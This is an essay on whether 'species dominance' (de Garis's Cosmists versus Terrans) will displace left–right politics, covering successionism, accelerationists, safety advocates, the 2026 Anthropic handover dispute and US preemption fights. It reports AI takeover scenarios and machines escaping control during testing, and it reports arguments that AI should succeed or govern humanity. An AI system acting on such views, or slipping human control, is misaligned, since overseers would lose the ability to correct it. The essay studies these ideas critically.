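# Will "species dominance" replace left versus right? Hugo de Garis's forecast and the politics of AI

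## Two early forecasts: de Garis's artilect war and Hughes's biopolitics

Hugo de Garis is an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. His term "species dominance" refers to the question of whether humans or machines should be the dominant species on Earth, and so whether people should build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He calls such machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". De Garis predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, and Terrans, who oppose building them because of that risk. He thought their quarrel would dominate the politics of the 21st century.

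If de Garis is right, the divide between left and right should matter somewhat less as AI improves. The opposing view is that left and right absorb each new technology, including AI, into their existing disputes. James Hughes, an American sociologist and bioethicist, has at different times held a mild version of de Garis's view and a firm version of the opposing one. De Garis was writing about the whole world, but most of the evidence on his forecast comes from the United States, which limits what anyone can conclude about other countries.

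### A quarrel bigger than capital

De Garis had the core of the idea by 1989, when he wrote an article describing the Cosmists and their opponents (then "Terras") and comparing them with the capitalist and communist factions of the 20th century. A book-length manuscript followed in 2001, the published book in 2005 and a short conference paper in 2008.

De Garis's forecast depends on a parallel between two political conflicts. In *The Artilect War* (2001), he writes that people in the 20th century fought over the question "Who should own capital?", and that the rival answers produced the capitalist and communist camps. He predicts that people in the 21st century will fight over who or what should be the dominant species, and more bitterly, because the survival of humanity depends on the answer. *The Artilect War*, his 2008 conference paper of the same name, places the conflict over capital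 in the 19th century as well as the 20th.

The idea that species dominance would push left versus right aside is an inference from this parallel. De Garis comes close to saying this in a reply to a reader who asked whether humanity had more pressing problems, such as nuclear war and the mass extinction of species. He answered that by the middle of the century those problems would matter less than the artilect issue. But an issue can rank first in importance without rearranging the parties. The question of capital ranked first and also rearranged them, so that in much of the industrial world people who disagreed about it voted for different parties.

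De Garis bases his confidence about the stakes on arithmetic. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with roughly 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at up to about 10 bits a second, so the whole brain processes up to about 10¹⁶ bits a second. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If engineers could store one bit on each atom and switch it in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process near 10⁴⁰ bits a second, about 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid could reach 10⁵² bits a second. These figures are upper limits on computing speed, which de Garis grants is not the same as intelligence. He notes that the best supercomputers of 2008 came close to the brain's rate but were far from intelligent. He expected neuroscientists to supply the missing knowledge once nanotechnology gave them better instruments.

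The politics starts with household robots. People buy machines that clean, teach and keep them company, and every few years they replace them with smarter ones. The owners notice that the gap between the machines' intelligence and their own is shrinking, and they start to ask how intelligent the makers will let them become. By then the industry is the largest in the world and millions of livelihoods depend on it. The American and Chinese militaries also keep developing the machines, because each fears that the other will have better robot soldiers. As the machines improve, the unease grows. Priests and speakers at local meetings take up the subject, and national politicians follow once it is safe.

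In the 2008 version, parties then form along Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg lines (the Cyborgs want to merge with machines). Arsonists attack robot factories and assassins kill the heads of AI companies. The 2001 version also has this violence, followed by a disaster, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or a weapons network slipping out of control. The public turns against intelligent machines, and the United Nations tries to ban those above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries refuse, because a country that obeys the ban loses its market to one that does not (in de Garis's example, Japan loses its market to Korea or China). Further incidents change their minds until probably every government is officially Terran. The remaining Cosmists go into hiding and later move to an asteroid, where a few hundred of them pose as miners or a religious order, build artilects and arm themselves.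 The war begins when the Terrans find out.

By 2008 de Garis had dropped both the ban and the asteroid. In this version, the Terrans seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists before artilects exist, and the Cosmists, who have anticipated this, strike back. Either way, billions of people die. He gets that number by extrapolating from the death tolls of major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The curve has only three points and would give the same toll for any great war of the 2090s, whatever the cause.

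De Garis admits to being torn, but when friends pressed him to choose, he chose the Cosmists. Among their strongest arguments, he thinks, is a nearly religious one, that building a godlike being would give scientists who cannot believe in the traditional gods something to serve. To show what would be lost by refusing, he imagines a visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that many-celled life can never evolve. There will be no plants, no people and no Beethoven. Most readers will call that a tragedy, and de Garis thinks that never building artilects would be the same tragedy one level up. The story is a good one, but the people making this choice, unlike bacteria, have opinions about their successors. To accept the comparison, they would have to judge their own replacement from the replacement's point of view.

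The Terran case is about risk, and it rests on how de Garis expected engineers to build artificial brains. He thought a brain was too complex to design, so engineers would have to evolve its circuits by repeatedly making random changes, testing the results and keeping what scored well. An engineer can get a working circuit this way without understanding it, but then nobody can predict how the finished mind will treat people or quantify the risk that the Cosmists want everyone to accept. Testing in the factory wouldn't solve the problem, because a machine near human level might escape control during the test. The only sure way to eliminate the risk is never to build such a machine. De Garis, whose own research used this evolutionary method, thought the Cosmists would find the argument very hard to refute. It does assume that only zero risk is acceptable, a standard people rarely apply elsewhere,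 although few other decisions endanger the whole species.

The Cyborgs hope to escape the choice by becoming artilects themselves, which de Garis calls naive. By his figures, an implant the size of a sugar crystal could out-compute the brain around it by a factor of trillions, so Terrans would see a person who had one as an "artilect in human disguise". Merging would keep the peace only if everybody did it at the same pace, and millions would refuse. Terrans would also be more frightened because they couldn't tell by looking who had an implant. He conceded to one correspondent that the human part of such a mind might still matter in the early years, while the implants were modest.

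### Where the forecast is weak

De Garis gauged public opinion by holding votes at his own lectures. At the end of a talk, he would ask the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to vote Cosmist and 90% Terran, but he reports that audiences split 50/50, or 60/40 one way or the other. This near-even split became one of his reasons for expecting a bitter conflict. However, people who attend lectures on godlike machines don't represent the public, and these audiences had just listened to a speaker who finds the prospect thrilling. Representative polls on building superhuman AI are a much better guide to public opinion.

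He did not fully trust the votes. His gut feeling was that when the choice became real, most people would be afraid and side with the Terrans. That guess weakens the parallel to capital. The quarrel over capital could organize politics for so long because each side was able to win elections, or at least to hold large countries. If most voters and every government are Terran, species dominance is a consensus that only a small, rich and determined minority rejects, and it no longer divides parties. Such a minority might still start a war, and the 2001 scenario needs only those few hundred people on their asteroid. But a conspiracy of that kind is little guide to how anyone else will vote.

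De Garis expected the heads of the AI industry to be Cosmists, partly from conviction and partly because a ban would cost them a fortune. He expected them to give their products a warm and fuzzy character and to avoid vivid talk of how intelligent artilects could become, so as not to alarm the public. Their opponents would be the mass of ordinary people who are afraid of what the owners are building. A socialist of 1920 would have recognized this as a class conflict, so the new divide may largely follow the old one between left and right.

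De Garis presents the choice as binary, build or don't build, but he admits that he exaggerated the divide between the two camps for dramatic effect and that most people share some of the views of both. The ban in his own scenario is also a matter of degree, because it sets a maximum level of machine intelligence, which politicians can negotiate as they do a tax rate.

De Garis's largest concession concerns "climbing time", his name for the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the moment when their intelligence shoots upward. If the climb takes less than about five years, he reckoned, people will not have time to sort themselves into camps and there will be no artilect war. Humans and artilects might still go to war, and the humans would lose. A sudden jump would make the whole debate irrelevant. He thought the climb would take at least ten years and would not begin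 before about 2030, because he expected engineers to copy the brain piece by piece as neuroscientists worked it out. His political forecast therefore depends on an engineering forecast that he said plainly might be wrong.

De Garis received a lot of press coverage, but fewer people agreed with him. After Wired interviewed him in 1997, Finney (1997), in the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared him with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected the machines to go into space but thought they would leave Earth alone for a time. Finney noted that de Garis, who was then working on a brain of a million neurons, had some way to go before his machines took over. The Crypt Newsletter called de Garis a "bona fide technoquack", and he reprinted the line in his own manuscript. On a BBC programme he argued with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who took the optimistic side. The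 documentary *Building Gods* presented his beliefs alongside those of Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics known for experiments with implants in his own arm.

Geraci (2008), writing in religious studies, finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. Geraci went on to describe de Garis's book as a religious apocalypse too. De Garis has little ground to object to the first two features, since he calls Cosmism a religion for scientists. The third fits only his Cyborgs, because in his main scenario the artilects get the new world and a great many humans die.

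### Hughes's third axis

Soon after de Garis finished his manuscript, Hughes published a milder forecast. He taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want people to be free to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind.

*Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) starts from the claim that two axes defined politics in the industrial countries during the 20th century. The economic axis divides people who favour the welfare state, unions, regulation and redistribution from people who oppose them. The cultural axis divides secular and cosmopolitan defenders of civil liberties and minority rights from nationalists and religious conservatives. Each is an axis because people's views on one of its issues predict their views on the others. Someone's opinion of unions, for example,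 is a good guide to their opinion of taxes but a poor guide to their opinion of sexual freedom.

Hughes argued that biotechnology was adding a third axis to politics, which he called biopolitics. At one end were the transhumanists, who would let people enhance themselves and choose their children's genes, and who would grant rights to any intelligent person, human or not. At the other were the "bio-Luddites", later "bioconservatives", who believed that rights belong to humans because they are human. The new axis would complicate the older ones by making allies of people who disagreed about everything else, but it "will not supplant" them, he wrote. He thought biopolitics was about where left and right had been in 1864, when Marx helped found the International Workingmen's Association, with intellectuals defining the sides and mass parties still to come.

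The people Hughes had in mind resemble de Garis's Cyborgs more than his Cosmists. Like de Garis, Hughes expected ordinary humans to find them threatening. De Garis saw that threat as grounds for a purge, but Hughes thought they were a minority who needed a strong liberal state and allies from earlier civil rights movements.

Hughes's best evidence was a fight over embryo research. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had often built coalitions of left and right against biotechnology, collected the signatures of more than a hundred bioethicists and progressives for a petition that in effect backed a Republican bill to make such research a crime. A third political axis should produce alliances of this kind. But when defenders of the research contacted the signers, many said they had not known they were endorsing criminal penalties. Both progressives and conservatives then issued rival petitions,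 which Hughes took as proof that biopolitics cut across left and right, though the episode could equally be a sign that the alliance was weak.

Hughes set out the theory at length in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, went further than Hughes and predicted that transhumanists against bioconservatives would replace left against right as the chief ideological divide of the century. The reviewer was on the same side of this supposed divide as Hughes but disagreed with him about the size of the state, attacking him over government health care, redistribution and the powers of the United Nations.

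Some of Hughes's allies also doubted that biopolitics formed a separate axis. Hughes (2009) reports in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* that Dale Carrico, a lecturer at Berkeley who shared his hopes for democratically regulated technology, rejected the idea. Carrico saw no reason for progressives to ally with libertarians just because both liked enhancement. Hughes kept the axis. He also dated mass biopolitics in the United States to Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision. That origin fits poorly with a politics meant to be independent of party, because abortion became one of the issues on which the two American parties differ most reliably.

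Hughes gave up the theory in December 2020. In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, he recalls that a third axis would have vindicated futurists such as FM-2030, who had predicted an "up-wing" politics beyond left and right (Hughes, 2020). FM-2030 was the chosen name of the Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who published an up-wing manifesto in 1973. He thought both left and right were too timid, and wanted a politics that aimed at longer lives and a future in space.

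Disputes over science had repeatedly split along existing party lines instead of producing anything of the kind. The left championed embryonic stem cell research and the right condemned it. The left accepted that climate change was real and urgent, while the right, according to Hughes, adopted the denials of corporate lobbyists. During the Covid pandemic, Americans' views on masks and lockdowns followed their party. The stem cell case is the most revealing, because in 2002 Hughes had cited the dispute over embryos as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

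Hughes explains the sorting mainly by education. People with degrees are more likely to expect to gain from new technology, and they trust scientists and regulators more. In a 2016 survey he cites, 53% of American college graduates said technology had increased their opportunities to advance at work, against about a third of those with no college education. In another survey, from 2018, 38% of people with postgraduate education thought automation had helped workers in general, against 19% of people without a college degree. Education had meanwhile become a strong predictor of party, so disputes about science easily became disputes between groups the parties already represented. Two shocks reinforced the sorting. The recession of 2008 put inequality back at the centre of politics, and the populist right turned against experts around 2016. American election rules probably help too. They keep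 third parties out, so a new movement has to join one of the two existing coalitions.

Hughes had strong reasons to want the theory to be true, so his retraction is a serious one, but it does not settle the matter for AI. He wrote as a man of the left, a month after a bitter election, and chose issues on which the parties had already taken sides. He also notes that education and wealth predict attitudes to existing technologies better than attitudes to future ones such as brain chips, so perhaps opinion on a technology does not divide along established political lines until it becomes an ordinary policy dispute. He thought the three-axis map still worked for placing the intellectuals who debate these issues. He treats AI only as a question of jobs and redistribution, which puts it on the economic axis, and does not discuss machines that might replace humanity.

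### Three tests for a new divide

A central political divide is the disagreement that best predicts which party people join and vote for, and around which parties organize. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that such conflicts compete. A new conflict displaces an old one when people come to care about it more, and it does so by splitting the old camps and uniting former enemies. In 1967, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to a few deep conflicts over nation, church, land and class, which lasted because parties, unions and churches had organized around them. Species dominance must therefore pass three tests. It must be salient enough to affect how people vote, not only what they tell pollsters. It must cut across the existing parties, so that party membership is a poor guide to opinion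 on it, at least until the parties realign around it. And organizations must form around it, either new parties where election rules allow them or, elsewhere, factions and pressure groups strong enough to hurt candidates who take the wrong side.

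## Are successionists, accelerationists and safety advocates the camps de Garis foresaw?

People who build AI now argue in public about something close to de Garis's question. The successionists are closest to his Cosmists. They hold that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be good or at least acceptable, but there are few of them. A much louder argument is between accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, and AI safety advocates, who want to slow it, regulate it or hold it back until it is safe, because it could be catastrophic. These two camps mostly don't match de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans, because they disagree mainly about speed and rules, and someone's view on speed is a poor guide to whether they would let machines take over.

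### The successionists

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whom Finney compared with de Garis, was the forerunner. In *Mind Children* (1988) he argued that robots would succeed humanity as its children, inheriting its knowledge and culture but not its genes. He thought this was good for the same reason that parents are glad when a child outdoes them. He later added that people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once they had nothing left to contribute. He accepted that biological humans might eventually vanish, but he pictured them first having a long, comfortable retirement funded by taxes on robot companies.

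Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by trial, error and reward. He gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023, and in 2025 he laid out the argument in four steps for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide on its behalf how the world should run; that researchers will work out how intelligence works; that they won't stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. Sutton concludes that AIs, or humans heavily augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride. He does not ask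 for human extinction, but he also does not make human survival a condition of succession.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession is likely, not that it is good. To argue that it is good, Sutton relies on a sense of cosmic progress that his listeners may not share. The last step is also weaker than it sounds, since the cleverest people do not run most countries. It holds only if the gap in intelligence is so wide that ordinary politics stops mattering.

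Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research firm, is more selective about what should succeed humanity. His "worthy successor" is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new things to value. Faggella expects humans to fade out sooner or later, and he can accept that if the successor is worthy. But he thinks an unconscious machine that killed everyone would be a disaster, so although he is a committed successionist, he wants international rules to slow the AI race.

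The most famous successionist remark comes second hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described hearing Google co-founder Larry Page argue with Elon Musk at a party. Page held that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds run free. He called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon. Tegmark does not report that Page welcomed human extinction, and Page has not set out his view at length, so the story is weak evidence of a political position.

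Musk has since moved toward Page. In 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, hands over to the operating system and then goes idle.) *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) points out that by October 2026 he was saying that if superintelligence reached other stars, this would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He still warns about the risks of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

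Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, is about Musk's bootloader metaphor. She suggests that humans may exist to bring a greater mind into being. She sees no shame in this, because people bootload for one another all the time, as immigrants did when they landed at Ellis Island. But the immigrants chose to make that sacrifice and knew whom they were making it for.

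In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that ideas like these spread because they relieve distress. People who follow AI closely find its risks painful to think about, especially if they also admire the technology or work on it. A belief that recasts humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable eases that pain, so it spreads whether or not it is true. This is a reason to be suspicious of successionism, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. A successionist could also reply that faith in human specialness is comforting too.

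An earlier paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), raises a stronger objection. It argues that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. Once machines do these things better, that need disappears, and whoever keeps humans in charge out of loyalty loses to a competitor who doesn't. Humanity could permanently lose its influence without any machine seizing power. If that is right, competition will determine the successor, and it does not select for moral worth. Faggella agrees about the danger, which is why he wants rules. Sutton answers that people have never controlled the distant future and should not feel entitled to. In his view, they can try to pass on good values, as they do with children, and leave the rest to the next generation.

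Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity plays. The successionists have no good reply. Sutton's argument starts from the premise that nobody speaks for humanity, and if that is true, nobody has the authority to give away humanity's place.

### Accelerationists against safety advocates

Accelerationism reached AI politics through "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which began on Twitter in 2022. Its founders wrote under pseudonyms. One, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They saw life and markets as a single process that captures more and more energy, and thought people should speed it up and stop trying to steer it. They sounded like Cosmists on one point, since they said they had no special loyalty to biological intelligence over other kinds.

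The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the cause's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. He listed existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas of the enemy. But Andreessen is not a Cosmist. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months earlier, he wrote that people would own and control AI like any other technology, and that it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His argument for speed assumes that AI will never become a rival to humans, whereas de Garis's Cosmists want speed because they expect it to.

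That assumption is harder to hold in 2026, and those who still want few rules have had to say what happens if machines surpass us. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. He also called AI-assisted bioweapon research a real threat. Yet he opposes regulating superintelligence now because he thinks a democratic government is meant to react to what its people want rather than get ahead of them.

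Ball, however, opposes succession as firmly as any Terran. In an October lecture at Harvard, he attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" in the industry, the shared belief that machines will inevitably replace humans as the force that drives society. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He argues that people who hold this belief, had they known five or ten years ago what today's AI could do, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. He admits that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball says that he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.

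Musk is harder to place in one camp. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that humans probably won't be in control in ten years, according to 赵's Chinese-language report, *马斯克最新访谈*. When the interviewer raised his old estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity, he did not disown it, and he said he would board a rocket with the same odds of blowing up. He thinks nobody can stop AI, so he would rather be involved and try to influence it. He favours light oversight, in which leading labs would meet every week or two to discuss safety and would inspect one another's models. Three months later, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

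The safety advocates look more like a single camp, but their objections differ. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is among the most pessimistic groups in the field. *The Problem*, by its researchers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", so its objection depends on the state of the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of these researchers, spent years on how to build a superintelligence that would do what humanity would want on reflection, and came to oppose building one because he concluded that nobody knows how. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is closer to the Terran position. Aguirre expects that on the present course people will lose or cede control to AI, and that superintelligence would be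 beyond anyone's control.

Some writers think this quarrel is already replacing left and right. In *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), James Pethokoukis revived FM-2030's "up-wing" label. He argued that the division between Up Wing and Down Wing, roughly people who welcome risky technological progress and people who fear it, matters more than the division between the parties.

The best evidence for a new political alignment comes from the cautious side. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, who was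 Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, also signed. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, won a similar mix of admirers. A year after it came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) listed both Bannon and the television host Whoopi Goldberg among those who had praised it.

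Bannon and Rice are certainly the kind of former enemies whom Schattschneider expected a new conflict to unite, but signing the Statement did not require either of them to leave a party, back a candidate from the other side or give up anything else they wanted. The Statement also has no counterpart in which famous conservatives and progressives ask for superintelligence soon, and an issue needs two sides before it can divide anyone. Some signers surely hope the ban never ends, and the public may never give its consent, but the text is not quite Terran, because it includes conditions for lifting the ban and a Terran would have left them out.

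### Two questions with separate answers

De Garis assumed that people who accepted machine rule would want to build advanced AI and that people who rejected it would want to stop. He left little room for "handover", an outcome that people in San Francisco now discuss constantly. In a handover, humanity lets AI direct its future, which makes AI the dominant species, as Cosmists want, but humanity survives, perhaps in great comfort.

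Teslo opposes the idea, and her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander has long sided with the safety advocates. He supported California's attempt to regulate advanced AI in 2024 and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between labs ends badly. He has also written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human values, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction.

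The table places seven people according to what they have said themselves.

| Person | May machines succeed humans? | How fast, and under what rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes, and people should embrace it | No centralized control |
| Faggella | Yes, if the successor is worthy | Slowly, under international rules |
| Musk | They probably will, and it could count as success | Nobody can stop it; rival labs should check one another |
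| Andreessen | No, AI stays a tool that people own | As fast as possible |
| Ball | No | Few rules for now |
| Alexander | They may govern, once people are satisfied they are aligned | Carefully, with regulation |
| Yudkowsky | Not with anything like current methods | Stop until someone knows how to do it safely |

Sutton and Andreessen both want few controls on AI but disagree completely about what the machines are for. Sutton's reason is partly political. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that central authorities might abuse their power or turn authoritarian, and that people should resist calls for centralized control. A libertarian who had never thought about succession could say the same. Faggella agrees with Sutton about succession but with the safety advocates about rules. Ball and Aguirre both want humans to stay in charge but would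 disagree about almost any AI bill.

Seven articulate people are not a representative sample, and ordinary supporters of either side may fit de Garis's camps more neatly. The only figure for the wider safety community is a guess by Teslo, cited in Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. She estimates that 30 to 40% of its members support handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the estimate is unreliable. If it is roughly right, though, the supposed Terrans include a large minority who would accept rule by the right kind of machine.

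### The November 2026 dispute over handover

The argument reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, share the belief that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions. The employees argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer. By the same reasoning, if AI also becomes better than any person at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control looks irrational and perhaps unethical.

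Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he sketched an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

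Anthropic's rivals had already begun to position themselves on the other side, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Amodei answered within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting it finish particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He was also open to limits on how far AI may build the next AI by itself. Such limits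 would affect Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

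Outsiders disagree about whether to believe him. The safety commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams does not believe it, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Both companies also have prominent safety researchers who reject handover, including Jan Leike at Anthropic and Boaz Barak at OpenAI. Everyone involved had commercial reasons to sound loyal to humanity. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handover was feeding a backlash. Their fear was reasonable, because that same week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

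Among the heads of major AI companies, only Musk comes close to defending the Cosmist side in public. De Garis's definition, taken literally, fits him, because he is building superintelligence while putting the risk of extinction as high as one in five. But he says he joined the effort because he could not stop it, and he has never asked voters to want superintelligence. Sutton openly argues for succession, but he is a scientist and does not run a leading lab.

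De Garis predicted that Cosmists at the head of the industry would keep quiet about their views. That makes his theory hard to test, because a leader who hides a belief in machine rule sounds the same as one who doesn't hold it. The difference matters less for party politics, because voters can't divide over a position that no one will publicly defend.

Mowshowitz thinks the public denials miss the point. He knows of no workable plan for keeping humans in control of machines far more intelligent than they are, so he sees not building such machines as the only real alternative to handover. If he is right, Wang, Altman and Amodei are all working toward an outcome they say they oppose, and the disagreement that matters is about whether to slow down. In September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a rift in the industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown, which,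 unlike succession, legislators can vote on.

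## How the American right and left fit AI into existing quarrels

The strongest case against de Garis is that the legislators who vote on AI already belong to parties, and AI just gives those parties new material for old quarrels. Conservatives who distrusted Silicon Valley over social media now distrust it over chatbots, and progressives who wanted to tax the rich want to tax the people AI is making rich. Hughes gave up his forecast of a new axis for much the same reason. The vocabulary also divides along familiar lines. Gage, in *AI Factions*, a field guide from the progressive Higher Ground Institute, notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one group, discrimination to another and child safety to Trump's MAGA movement. The tech right sees it as a cover for big companies that want to write their own rules.

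### The Republican fight over preemption

The tech right consists of investors and founders who support Trump and want few rules for AI. They include Andreessen and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. The populists, among them Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, think large technology companies prey on families and workers. The two sides have fought mainly over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules.

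Sacks wants "One Rulebook for AI". He argues that without it, state laws will "stymie innovation" and let China "race ahead", as Lee (2025) reports with some scorn in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*. Under differing state laws, a company that sells one model across the country may have to build it to meet the strictest state's rules. The populists answer that Congress has passed very little on AI, so removing the state laws would leave the companies almost free of rules.

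Republicans first tried to pass preemption in the summer of 2025, as a moratorium on state AI laws inside Trump's budget package. It divided the party for weeks. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but it fell through, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the moratorium, which Blackburn and another Republican, Susan Collins, had sponsored with two Democrats. Senators were less united than the count suggests, because Cruz and others who had wanted the moratorium voted against it once it was certain to fail.

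In December, Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Their proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump had endorsed the effort, and Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the defeat made him look weak in his own party.

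Trump then bypassed Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal money from them, and directed Sacks and the White House science office to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress. It made an exception for child safety laws, where the populists were strongest.

The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to hold back state laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. It sent its framework to Congress in March 2026. The same day, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026). Republicans needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate. Ted Lieu, who chairs the House Democrats'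 commission on AI, replied that "we don't take orders from the White House", as quoted by PYMNTS.

By June, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that she would accept preemption of some state laws in return for online protections for children, age verification and a law against unauthorized deepfakes. A rival draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years and made some developers address risks before releasing a model. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now campaigns for AI safeguards, complained that it turned the floor on state regulation into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported. The dispute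 continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

Blackburn's demands were ordinary political ones. She was willing to give up some state laws in exchange for protections for children and musicians, and none of her demands concerned machines escaping human control.

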